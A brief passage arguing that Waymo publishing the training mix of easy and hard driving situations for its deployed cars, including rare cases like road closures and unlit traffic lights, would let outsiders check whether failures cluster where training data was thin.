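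Waymo's researchers published the mix of easy and hard driving used to train Bronstein and colleagues' experimental planner. If the company also published this mix for its deployed cars, along with the share of road closures and unlit traffic lights in training before and after each fix, outsiders could begin to check whether the cars fail most often in the situations that were rarest in training.
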